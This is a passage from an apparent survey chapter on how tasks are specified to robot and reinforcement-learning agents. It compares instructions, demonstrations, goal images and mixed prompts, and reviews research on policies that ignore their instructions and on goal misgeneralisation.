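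Swamy and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way can eventually match the expert's average reward, even though it starts each episode without knowing the hidden fact. An agent can do the same without a live expert by practising in the environment and adjusting its behaviour until it is statistically similar to the expert's. In the running-robot experiment, extra history sharply reduced performance when the agent only copied recordings, but not when it was trained with DAgger.

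This guarantee requires that the agent's observations eventually reveal the hidden fact and that the agent can recover from its early mistakes. The delivery robot meets both conditions when it doesn't know whether a door is open, because it can push the door and go round if the door is closed. But it can't recover from choosing the wrong room, because it can deliver only once.

For agents that practise with DAgger, the average shortfall per step over a very long episode is at most

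ε × H

where ε is the error that remains in the long run when the agent imitates the expert, and H limits how much it costs the expert to recover from any one mistake. For agents that learn only from recordings, the corresponding limit is the sum of all the errors in the episode, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends this analysis to hidden facts that change during an episode and to disturbances that even the expert can't see.

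More recordings don't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to another recording that contains the agent's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording. An agent with only recordings needs some assumptions about what the expert knew.

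A demonstration in the agent's input can help if it comes from the same context. If the robot receives a recording of a courier who made the trip this morning, it can infer what the notice said from the courier's choice of door, so the expert's extra knowledge becomes an advantage.

### Taking the goal to a new place

A demonstration from a different environment can still convey the goal, but the agent has to work out its own route. *DescribeWorld* tests this in a grid world based on Minecraft. The agent sees one demonstration of a task, such as building a house and then going to the lumber shop, and then has to complete the same task in a new world. It never receives a written description.

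The agent in this study has three parts. A *describer* turns the demonstration into a sentence, an *instructor* writes the intermediate steps, and an *executor* carries them out. Agents that used language this way did better on new tasks, but they still failed tests that required combining familiar ideas in new ways, such as laying an iron floor after learning to build an iron shrine and lay a wooden floor. The executor often worked well without any information about the overall task, so carrying out the individual steps seems to have been the easier part.

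A sender can also show only a picture of the result, without the route. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used robot recordings and first-person human videos to train a robot policy to act on a goal image. The policy could pursue different goals, including new ones, without any change to its weights. With 14,600 hours of robot data alone, it succeeded in 20.0% of attempts across 20 real-world tasks it hadn't trained for. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. After further training, it could also follow images that showed the goal from a person's viewpoint.

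### Turning a recording into text

*StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot policy a processed version of a demonstration. A vision-language model divides the recording into subgoals, such as reaching for the handle of a blue mug. A program then writes down how the gripper moved during each subgoal, in three dimensions and across the camera image. The policy receives this text and an image for each subgoal, along with its usual instruction and camera views.

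They tested the policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes details such as lighting, camera position and object layout. The table shows what happened when they changed the demonstration without retraining the policy.

| Demonstration | Success on LIBERO | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| Text only | 98.8% | 84.4% |
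| Images only | 92.9% | 75.7% |
| None | 62.4% | – |
| From the wrong task | 44.9% | – |

The text alone was almost as useful as the text with the images. This suggests that most of the useful information was in the order of the subgoals and the movements needed for each, rather than in the appearance of the scene. The policy also needed little detail about the route, since reducing the demonstration from ten subgoal images to three changed its success rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

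This doesn't show that a short written instruction could replace the recording, because the text included measurements of the expert's movements and subgoals that another model had already worked out. The images contained much of the same information, but the policy would have had to extract it. A policy trained on image-only demonstrations from the start still scored lower on LIBERO-Plus than one trained on text alone (78.7% compared with 85.0%), so unfamiliarity with image-only demonstrations doesn't fully explain the difference. On the unaltered LIBERO tasks, the policy trained on images did slightly better (98.4% compared with 97.3%), so images seem to help more when the new scene looks like the recorded one.

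The low score without a demonstration also overstates how much the policy needed one. A similar policy that had never used demonstrations succeeded 96.6% of the time on LIBERO. The policy in the table had probably learned to rely on the demonstration for information it could have got from the instruction and the cameras.

On LIBERO-Plus, the full system outperformed the policy without demonstrations by 23.5 percentage points when the camera moved, but by only 0.1 points when the layout of the objects changed. With a new layout, the demonstration still conveyed the task but no longer showed the right movements. The demonstrations may not account for all of the improvement, because only the full system was trained to describe its own movements in words.

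On August 1, 2026, *StellaVLA* ranked first on VLA-Arena, a benchmark that tests robot policies on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. Its overall score was 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for π0.5, which had no demonstration. It scored 0.80 with unfamiliar objects at every level of difficulty. On long tasks, its score fell from 1.00 at the easiest level to 0.02 and 0.00 at the harder ones, where the other policies also failed almost completely. A fixed demonstration can't provide a new plan once the robot has drifted from the recorded route.

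On a real robot arm, the policy succeeded in 85% of attempts at familiar tasks and 75% when the objects were different. It also attempted a task it hadn't trained on, which was to put blocks into the top drawer instead of the second one. It failed all ten times, although on average it got further than the two policies that had no demonstration.

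## Which kind of specification works best when they are compared directly?

No kind of specification has worked best in every direct comparison. Instructions have worked better than demonstrations on some tasks and worse on others, and agents given two kinds together have usually done better than agents given only one.

A fair comparison would keep the agent, training and test tasks the same and change only how the task is specified, but this is hard to arrange. Even Meta Motivo, a single model that accepts rewards, poses and recordings, had a different test for each. When researchers do use the same tasks, one format often gets more training data than another, or a better network to process it.

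### Instructions against demonstrations

*BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) trained one robot policy to accept either a sentence or a video of a person doing the task. Their data covered 100 tasks, with 25,877 robot demonstrations and 18,726 human videos. One encoder turns a sentence into 512 numbers and another does the same for a video. The rest of the policy is the same for both.

The robot then attempted 29 new tasks, most of which combined objects that had never appeared together in training. It succeeded 44% of the time on average across 24 of these tasks, without a robot demonstration of any of them. On four of the new tasks, even policies trained on more than 300 demonstrations of that one task never succeeded.

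The 44% average doesn't show whether sentences or videos worked better, and the design would have made any difference harder to detect anyway. The video encoder at first overfitted to the scenes in its training videos, so Jang and colleagues also trained it to predict the numbers representing the matching sentence. The encoded video then carried largely the same information as the sentence, and details that appeared only in the video could be lost.

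*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (Yu and Mooney, 2022) made a cleaner comparison. A simulated robot arm had to put one of three objects into one of two containers. A robot that chose at random and never dropped anything would succeed one time in six. The instructions referred to objects by name, colour or shape, and to containers by colour or position, which made 300 tasks.

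The policies learned from the same 200 scripted demonstrations of each training task. At test time, they received an instruction, one demonstration of the new task, or both. The first test covered 102 tasks with new objects, colours and shapes. In the second, the robot had already handled all the objects, and only some of the colours and shapes in the instructions were new.

| What the policy receives | New objects, colours and shapes | New colours and shapes only |
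|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary task number | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| An instruction | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| A demonstration | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Both | 25.8% | 31.6% |

Demonstrations did better than instructions in the first test, by 3.7 percentage points, and worse in the second, by 5.4. The standard deviations of these results ranged from about 2 to 6 points, so neither lead is certain. The reversal does have a plausible explanation. A demonstration of "put the blue object in the left bin" might show a blue cup when the robot's own scene contains a blue toy table, so the robot has to work out that the colour mattered and the cup didn't. But when the object is new, a demonstration shows what the unfamiliar name refers to. A researcher can therefore favour one format by choosing which part of the task is new.

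The ranking also depended on the encoder. In the results above, the language encoder was pretrained and the demonstration encoder learned from scratch. Yu and Mooney also tried the first test with CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, as a frozen encoder for both formats. Success with an instruction fell slightly, to 14.4%, but success with a demonstration fell sharply, to 3.5%. The demonstrations contained as much information as before, but CLIP had been trained mostly on real photographs and probably couldn't distinguish the simulated demonstrations well enough.

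### Why two messages can be better than one

In Yu and Mooney's tasks, the demonstration and the language instruction each resolve an ambiguity in the other. Suppose a demonstration shows a vase going into a red container at the front left, but in the robot's own scene the red container is at the back right and a green one is at the front left. The robot can't tell from the demonstration whether the demonstrator chose the container for its colour or its position. The instruction "put the fountain vase in the red container" specifies the colour, but a robot that has never encountered the words "fountain vase" needs the demonstration to know which of the three objects to pick up.

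A robot that handled objects perfectly and guessed when unsure would succeed half the time with the demonstration, a third of the time with the instruction and every time with both. In the first test, using both raised the success rate by only 5 percentage points over the better single format. Limited physical skill explains part of the gap, since even a policy trained directly on the test tasks succeeded only 69.3% of the time.

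Yu and Mooney also measured how many demonstrations the added sentence could replace. They further trained the policy that received only a demonstration, using extra demonstrations of the test tasks. It succeeded 24.6% of the time with 25 extra demonstrations per task and 26.1% with 50, compared with 25.8% for the policy that received one demonstration and one sentence. The sentence therefore replaced roughly 50 demonstrations per task, or about 5,000 in total, though this estimate is imprecise because the results for 25 and 50 are so close. With 100 extra demonstrations per task, success rose to 32.9%, well above what the added sentence achieved.

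Two messages can be valuable together even if each is useless alone. Suppose the delivery robot has a recording of a courier going through the left door to the south-east room, and the sentence "deliver to the room opposite that one".

- From the recording and the knowledge that it needs a different room, the robot learns which door is open but still has three rooms to choose from. Its expected return from going is 10/3 − 4 ≈ −0.7, so it should stay put.
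- From the sentence alone it learns nothing about which room is right, so it should stay put again.
- From both, it learns the door and the room, and it earns 6.

*Language-guided Task Adaptation for Imitation Learning* (Goyal, Mooney and Niekum, 2023) introduces two benchmarks in which the agent receives a demonstration of a related task and a sentence describing how the new task differs, such as "go to the opposite side of the wide table". The agent rearranges furniture on a small grid in one benchmark and walks to a position in a room in the other.

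Their main method predicts the new goal from the sentence and the final state of the demonstration. It also learns a distance d between states, and rewards each step from s to s′ by how much closer it brings the agent to the predicted goal ĝ:

reward = d(s, ĝ) − d(s′, ĝ)

The agent then practises with this reward. With sentences in people's own words and a fixed amount of practice, it achieved 68% as many successes at rearranging furniture as an agent given the true goal, and 74% as many at walking to a position. With sentences from templates, the figures were 87% and 94%. Most of the shortfall came from predicting the wrong goal.

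Much of the agent's success came from practice on the new task. A second method, which adjusts the agent's actions directly without such practice, succeeded only 15.3% of the time at rearranging and 3.9% at walking when given people's own wording. Goyal and colleagues call their setting zero-shot because the agent gets no demonstration of the new task, but the rule set by Kirk and colleagues excludes practice in the test environment. The benchmarks are also designed so that neither message is enough by itself. They can therefore test whether an agent can combine two messages, but not how often real tasks require it.

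### Using goal images to teach a robot to follow words

*Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) points out that instructions and *goal images*, which show the finished scene, have opposite strengths. Goal images need no labeling during training, because any state in a recording can serve as a goal, as in hindsight experience replay. But a user with a new task would often have to do it first to photograph the result. Instructions are easy for the user to give, but someone has to write one for every training recording.

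Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, used goal images to make up for a shortage of robot recordings labelled with instructions. They had 7,000 labelled recordings and 47,000 unlabelled ones. A single policy learned from all of them, with one encoder for instructions and another for goal images. They trained the encoders to give similar outputs for an instruction and a goal image that specify the same task, so that what the policy learned from goal images would carry over to instructions.

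An instruction usually describes a change and not a whole scene. "Move the metal pan to the left" doesn't mention the sink or the colour of the wall. The image encoder therefore receives two pictures, one from the start of the recording and one from the end, and represents the difference between them. The loss for matching an instruction to the right change is

loss = −log [ exp(c⁺/τ) / (exp(c⁺/τ) + Σ exp(c⁻/τ)) ]

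where c⁺ is the similarity between the instruction and its own change, each c⁻ is its similarity to a change from another recording, and τ is a constant. The loss is small only if the correct match is much closer than all the others. At first, the encoders learned a shortcut, which was to match instructions to changes in the same kitchen scene whatever the task. He and Myers explain that they prevented this by drawing up to half of the wrong matches from the same scene.

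The main test compared ways of training policies on 15 tasks in three real scenes. It did not compare kinds of specification, because every policy received instructions. A policy trained only on the 7,000 labelled recordings failed all 15 tasks. Myers and colleagues' method did significantly better than every alternative on eight tasks and about as well as the best alternative on the other seven. They describe all 15 instructions as unseen, but He and Myers describe them as a mix of new instructions and ones well covered by the training data.

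The policy trained only on labelled data had less than a seventh of the recordings, so its failure doesn't mean that instructions are a poor way to specify tasks. Two things could explain why the method beat the other policies that used both kinds of data. It represented changes, and it started from CLIP, whereas the others used encoders with less relevant pretraining. He and Myers note that the method isn't suited to an instruction like "pour the water slowly", because a goal image of the full glass looks the same however fast somebody poured.

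### Five formats for one model

In *Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single vision-language-action model (VLA) on five kinds of message, with about the same number of examples of each. They tested it on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks, in an environment that wasn't in the training data. The robot gets five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before it fails.

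The easy version of the test used pictures and videos from the test environment. The hard version used pictures of objects from the web, handwritten instructions, and goal images and videos from other environments and camera angles. The scores are for the larger of two models, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Message | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Typed instruction | 2.99 | – |
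| Picture of a written instruction | 3.58 | 3.14 |
| Sentence with pictures in place of object names | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Video of about four frames | 3.60 | 3.00 |
| Goal image | 3.26 | 1.25 |

The model did better with a picture of a written instruction than with a typed one, although both contain the same kind of information. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mix of training data is responsible, because messages with images outnumbered typed instructions by almost four to one. When they trained the same model on typed instructions alone, its score on that format rose to 3.49, close to the best of the picture formats. Using an equal number of examples per format therefore slightly favors the four picture formats, since training on one can improve performance on the others.

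Goal images were the worst of the four picture formats in both versions, and by far the worst in the hard one. Increasing the model from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the hard score for videos from 1.70 to 3.00 but left the score for goal images at about 1.3. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in a single image, but the same format scored 3.26 when the picture came from the robot's own surroundings. A more complete explanation is that a goal image from another environment differs from the robot's view in almost every respect, and only one of those differences shows what the robot should do. A video makes the relevant change easier to identify because the background stays fixed while the object moves. Myers and colleagues solved the same problem by also giving their encoder a starting picture.

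### Adding a goal image to an instruction

*GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives existing VLAs a goal image as well as an instruction. An image-editing model uses the robot's first camera view and the instruction to generate an image of what the scene should look like at the end, so the user doesn't have to supply one. Most of each VLA's weights stay frozen, and the rest train for a single pass through the data.

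In four simulated tasks with a Google robot, this raised the success rate of a VLA called CogACT from 74.5% to 80.5%. With varied lighting, backgrounds and surrounding objects, the rate rose from 61.3% to 74.7%. The sender provided no extra information, since the drawing was based on a sentence and a camera view that the policy already had. The image editor used its pretraining to work out where things should go, so the policy no longer had to. Similarly, the policy in *StellaVLA* made better use of a demonstration as text than as images.

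Fang and colleagues also tried removing the instruction and keeping only the goal image.

| What CogACT receives besides the camera view | Grasping | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 80.8% | 15.0% |
| Instruction and goal image | 86.9% | 43.1% |
| Goal image | 0% | 0% |

The zeros come from a test that heavily favoured language, so they don't prove that robots need it. CogACT had learned to act on instructions during extensive pretraining, but had only one pass to learn about goal images, with most of its weights frozen. Training also became unstable without the instruction. The OGBench results with image goals and Zhao and colleagues' easy test both suggest that a policy trained on goal images from the start can use them well. The zeros do show that a policy can fail completely when the task format it was trained on is removed, even if the replacement describes the task more precisely.

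Adding a second specification can also lower performance. On one set of LIBERO tasks, another VLA, OpenVLA, succeeded 84.7% of the time with only an instruction, 89.5% with an instruction and a good goal image, and 50.4% with an instruction and a degraded one. Even a good image couldn't make up for a missing skill, since OpenVLA never managed to open a drawer and put an apple inside, with or without a goal image.

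### Replacing the instruction with a typical outcome

Some instructions leave out the detail that determines success. "Open the drawer" doesn't specify how far, so a robot may stop slightly too soon. *CORE* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction with a summary of successful outcomes. An encoder learns to give similar outputs for the final states of successful attempts at the same task, even if the attempts took different routes. The method then averages the most common kinds of outcome into a single list of numbers, which the policy receives in place of the encoded instruction.

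The comparison used the same robot demonstrations and underlying policies for both messages. These are the success rates for one of those policies, MP1.

| Tasks | Neither message | Instruction | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 in Meta-World | 81.7% | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| 10 in RoboTwin | 68.3% | 69.7% | 79.4% |
| 5 on a real arm | 69.0% | 67.0% | 85.0% |

The instruction made almost no difference. All the tasks were in the training data, and MP1 succeeded so often without either the instruction or the outcome summary that it must have had another way to identify the task. A sentence that only named the task therefore added little, whereas the outcome summary also conveyed where the objects should end up. Instructions could have helped more in a test with several plausible tasks in each scene.

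The outcome summary had two further advantages over the instruction. It drew on additional recordings of people or robots doing the task, 50 per task on the real arm, while the instruction came with no extra data. Its encoder was also trained to recognise successful outcomes, while the text encoder was frozen and general-purpose. That training could make a large difference, since MP1's average on four Meta-World tasks fell from 85.7% to 67.4% when Sheng and colleagues used a frozen, general-purpose visual encoder for the outcomes instead. The experiment is good evidence for showing robots what success looks like, but it can't separate the benefit of pictures from that of the extra training.

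### Mixed prompts

Robot developers now combine more than two kinds of specification. Ma and colleagues report that prompts for the robot policy π0.7 contain language, metadata about behaviour and images of subgoals. They credit this mixture with helping the policy combine familiar skills in new ways and giving users more control over how it carries out a task. In principle, each part can supply information the others lack. The language can identify the relevant object, the images can show where it should go, and the metadata can describe aspects of the behaviour that a picture of the result would not reveal.

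A policy that accepts more than one kind of specification should also cope when one is missing. Ma and colleagues trained their model to accept an instruction and a goal image, but left out the image in 20% of training examples so that the model could also work from words alone. When they later trained it for particular tasks, they left out the instruction 10% of the time, which made the model rely more on the image. CogACT had not been trained with missing inputs before it was tested without its instruction.

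A single goal image can specify many details. In one of Ma and colleagues' demonstrations, an image showed which bin was for toy cars, which was for plush toys, which of two books went on top and where the stack should stand. An instruction would have to mention each detail separately, and Xu and Wu found that people leave out more as tasks get longer.

The goal images' contribution to the model's success rate is less clear. The version trained only on robot data succeeded 11.5% of the time on 50 simulated RoboTwin tasks, with a type of robot it had never trained on. The earlier policy π0.5, which received instructions but no goal images, succeeded 1.1% of the time. But the two models also differed in their training data and in how they represented movement, and either difference could account for much of the gap.

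## Do agents follow the specification or a shortcut?

A robot that succeeds when given an instruction and a goal image may have used both, one or neither. It can succeed without either if its camera view is enough to identify the task. An agent that learns to identify tasks this way may later ignore an instruction or goal image that fully specifies the task.

Suppose the delivery robot trains in many buildings, and floor colour always predicts the destination. In blue-floored buildings, for example, the parcel always goes to the north-east room. The robot receives the room's coordinates every time, but it can choose the right room just by looking at the floor. Knowing the room was worth 3 when the robot had no other way to find out, but in these buildings the coordinates are worth nothing, so the robot has no incentive to learn to use them. If someone later sends it to the south-west room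 of a blue-floored building, it may go to the north-east room anyway.

### When the scene predicts the instruction

Many robot datasets have the same flaw. People usually record one task many times in one scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use a standard inequality to show how little a policy can then gain from its instructions:

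I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ adds about the correct action a once the policy has seen the image v. The right side, which limits it, is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. This limit is 2 bits if every scene has four equally likely instructions, but only about 0.24 bits if one instruction accounts for 97% of the recordings in a scene and three others for 1% each.

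*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) adds that a policy that ignores language can come within this small amount of the best possible training loss and is simpler to learn. This proves that a simple shortcut exists, but not that training will produce it.

Lian and colleagues measured how far the shortcut can go by training a VLA with its instructions hidden.

| Tasks | Success with instructions | Success without |
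|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three LIBERO sets, each scene has only one task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene, and the 9.8% score is about what a skilled policy would get by picking one of them at random. Evidence from two large sets of real-world recordings is weaker. The training loss is about 60% higher without instructions (0.13) than with them (0.08), though Lian and colleagues call the two comparable.

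Even a camera angle can act as a cue. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained the VLA π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When the robot received the second instruction from viewpoint A, it often carried out the first. For two datasets with no viewpoints or instructions in common, they derive a measure of how strongly viewpoint and instruction are linked:

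strength of the link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of viewpoints and instructions within the two datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one instruction, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four viewpoints and four instructions, all equally common and freely combined, C is 8 and the strength of the link falls to 0.33.

Variety helps only if viewpoints and instructions are combined freely. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

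### How to test whether an agent uses its message

An agent that does the wrong task may have received too little information, or it may have ignored what it received. Researchers can investigate by changing the specification while keeping the scene the same.

| Change | If the behaviour stays the same | If the behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the message | The agent understands both versions or ignores both | The wording affects the agent |
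| Remove the message or replace it with nonsense | The agent didn't need it in this scene | The agent needs it, or the strange input disrupts the agent |
| Request another task that is possible in the scene | The agent ignores the request | The agent follows the request, provided that it attempts the new task |
| Add a second message that contradicts the first | The agent relies on the first | The agent relies on the second, or the conflict disrupts it |

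The most informative test is to request a different task, as long as the request clearly identifies an object that the robot can see, reach and handle. Otherwise, missing information could explain a failure. The tester also has to record which task the robot attempts, because a robot that reaches for the right object and drops it has still followed the instruction.

Tests with reworded instructions can overstate how well a policy follows language. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change, and rewording the instructions caused the second-smallest average drop in success. But OpenVLA-OFT, one of the least affected models, did about as well on LIBERO-Object when the instruction was blank. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot that moved nearly the same way when its instruction was "xxx". The robot also reached for a bottle of salad dressing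 that was no longer there.

Removing the instruction can also be a misleading test of whether a policy follows language, because a missing instruction can disrupt a policy that wouldn't have followed a new one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the instruction reduced π0's success on LIBERO from 94.2% to 18.5%, and the newer π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%. These drops suggested that π0 depended much more on language, but when asked for different tasks in the same scenes, π0 completed only 9.6% and π0.5 completed 13.2%.

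### What robots do when the instruction changes

Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and recorded which object the gripper touched. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked for a different object in each scene and recorded which one the robot clearly tried to reach or handle. They also tested two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video as well as actions.

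| Test | Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the familiar object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| | π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| | π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real robots | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
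| | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Every policy usually chose the familiar object. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, π0.5 completed the familiar task 60.9% of the time without being told to.

The result also depends on which part of the instruction changes. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) found that π0.5 succeeded 29.3% of the time when they changed the object to pick up, but failed in all 260 attempts when they changed the destination. Some of these attempts were in LIBERO-Goal scenes, where π0.5 had learned to tell ten instructions apart. It may have learned to recognise the ten sentences without learning to recombine their parts.

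When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from one set of scenes, average success on the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The policies had therefore been able to do some of the tasks they failed, but the familiar object had distracted them.

Jiang and colleagues found that simple classifiers could identify the requested object from the networks' internal activity with high accuracy. Changing the instruction also altered the networks' intermediate predictions of what the robot should do. However, the words contributed little to the final action compared with the image, and the networks' attention could stay on the original object, so a classifier can detect information that the rest of the network hardly uses.

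Changing the image instead of the words gives a similar result. In *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite instructions produced clearly different movements when the policy had the matching image. The difference largely disappeared when the image was missing or came from another moment in the same scene.

### Getting robots to follow new instructions

Fang and colleagues propose a fix that leaves the original policy unchanged. At each step, the robot predicts one action with the instruction (a₁) and one without it (a₀), then exaggerates the difference:

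action = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Suppose that the gripper would move 10 cm left, towards the familiar object, without an instruction, but only 4 cm left with the instruction. The instruction therefore shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. If ω is 3, this shift is tripled, and the gripper moves 8 cm right (−10 + 3 × 6 = 8), towards the requested object. If ω is too large, the movements become inaccurate.

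The best version trains a separate policy without language to predict a₀. This raised π0.5's success on requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often π0.5 completed the familiar task instead from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the method was better at preventing the wrong task than at completing the right one. On a real robot, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

Randomly leaving out the instruction during training, a common way to prepare image generators for this technique, made the problem worse. On one set of tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with the exaggerated difference.

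A few demonstrations of the alternative tasks helped more. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each familiar task and up to two of each alternative. The table combines their results for four alternative tasks on a real robot, with ten attempts at each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with the difference exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
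| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Hou and Zhao had less success as they added tasks. Training on one new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, though the policy could have achieved this by memorising the task. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success from 0% to 28%, but training on 16 tasks lowered it from 26.2% to 6.2%. They trained only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card, so more extensive training might have worked better.

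The choice of extra data matters as well as the amount. Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object from both of their camera viewpoints, so the viewpoint no longer identified the task. Success on the original instructions with swapped viewpoints rose from 20% to 75%. Generating artificial images from the missing viewpoints instead, without any new recordings, raised success to 55%.

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their objective favors representations of the action that help predict the instruction beyond what can be predicted from the image alone. This raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on four tasks in unfamiliar simulated scenes. That test didn't swap instructions within a scene, so it is only indirect evidence that the robot had learned to follow them.

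Policies can do much better if the same scene is used for many tasks during training. In *JEPA-WAM*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 11 tasks that shared objects, containers and movements. The better of π0 and FastWAM succeeded 77.3% of the time in familiar conditions. Adding generated images of the completed task raised this to 87.3%. The gain was larger with new distracting objects, from 47.2% to 74.5%.

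Stronger policies can sometimes overcome a habit from training. *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that had learned to put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the robot was told to do the reverse, its policy did much better than earlier models. The robot could also move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite trip, but it needed generated images of each subgoal to do so.

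### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had already demonstrated a related problem in game-playing agents. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

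The reward had been correct throughout, but getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in training. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, even though an agent that missed all of those coins would have lost at most 2% of its reward.

More variation doesn't always help this much. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, presumably because the corner was still a good guide to where the cheese was.

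*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to follow a partner. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner often showed it the right order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though its observations included the negative rewards, and did far worse than if it had acted at random.

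The agent that followed the bad partner could still navigate well. When its view was turned upside down, however, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill. The paper's definition of goal misgeneralisation excludes such failures by requiring the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and traced it to the colour channel the agent happened to use to detect its target. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes training levels by whether the true goal and a substitute require different behaviour. The risk that an agent will pursue the substitute is greatest when levels that require different behaviour are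 very rare in training but common afterwards.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the new levels without reward information, so this was not zero-shot policy transfer.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed many of the examples to produce the problem, so it isn't clear how common it is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to find out whether the training predicts the goal an agent pursues.

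### Why coordinates, sentences and demonstrations fail differently

Agents that receive goal coordinates are less likely to learn to ignore them. Hindsight experience replay pairs each state with many different goals, so the agent can't infer its goal from the state alone. An agent that ignored its coordinates also couldn't score 98% on a benchmark with several goals in the same maze. The more likely problem is that the agent can't interpret coordinates outside its training range, such as those of the shifted room in *Before We Adapt*. Changing the coordinates in a familiar room would not reveal this problem, so a tester also has to move the room.

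Agents can ignore sentences more easily because robot datasets often have only one per scene, so the scene alone can reveal the task. Testing in a new scene can hide the problem if that scene also makes the task obvious. A better test is to request several tasks in the same scene. Hou and Zhao point out that if a scene has k tasks, a policy that ignores language can succeed at no more than 1/k of them on average.

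An agent can rely too much on demonstrations. If every demonstration in training shows an expert doing the right task, nothing in training teaches the agent when to stop copying. *StellaVLA* succeeded less often with a demonstration of the wrong task than with none, although it still had the correct instruction.

Language models can also copy examples too literally. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten examples of evaluating an expression. Each expression had two unknown variables, whose values had to be requested. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?". The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but every example had included a question first.

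Adding more expert demonstrations wouldn't solve this, because the agent would earn reward by copying in all of them. Shah and colleagues mention a proposal to train the sphere-visiting agent with a wider range of partners, so that it learns which ones to follow. The delivery robot could train with some recordings from days when a different door was open, so that it has a reason to check the door before following the courier.

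## What does each kind of specification cost, and how much does it buy?

A specification is worth obtaining if the increase in the agent's expected return outweighs the effort of producing it. Knowing the right room raises the delivery robot's expected return by 3, and also knowing which door is open raises it by another 3. A sender should therefore spend up to 3 to find out about the door, but only if the robot also learns the room.

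### The case for written descriptions

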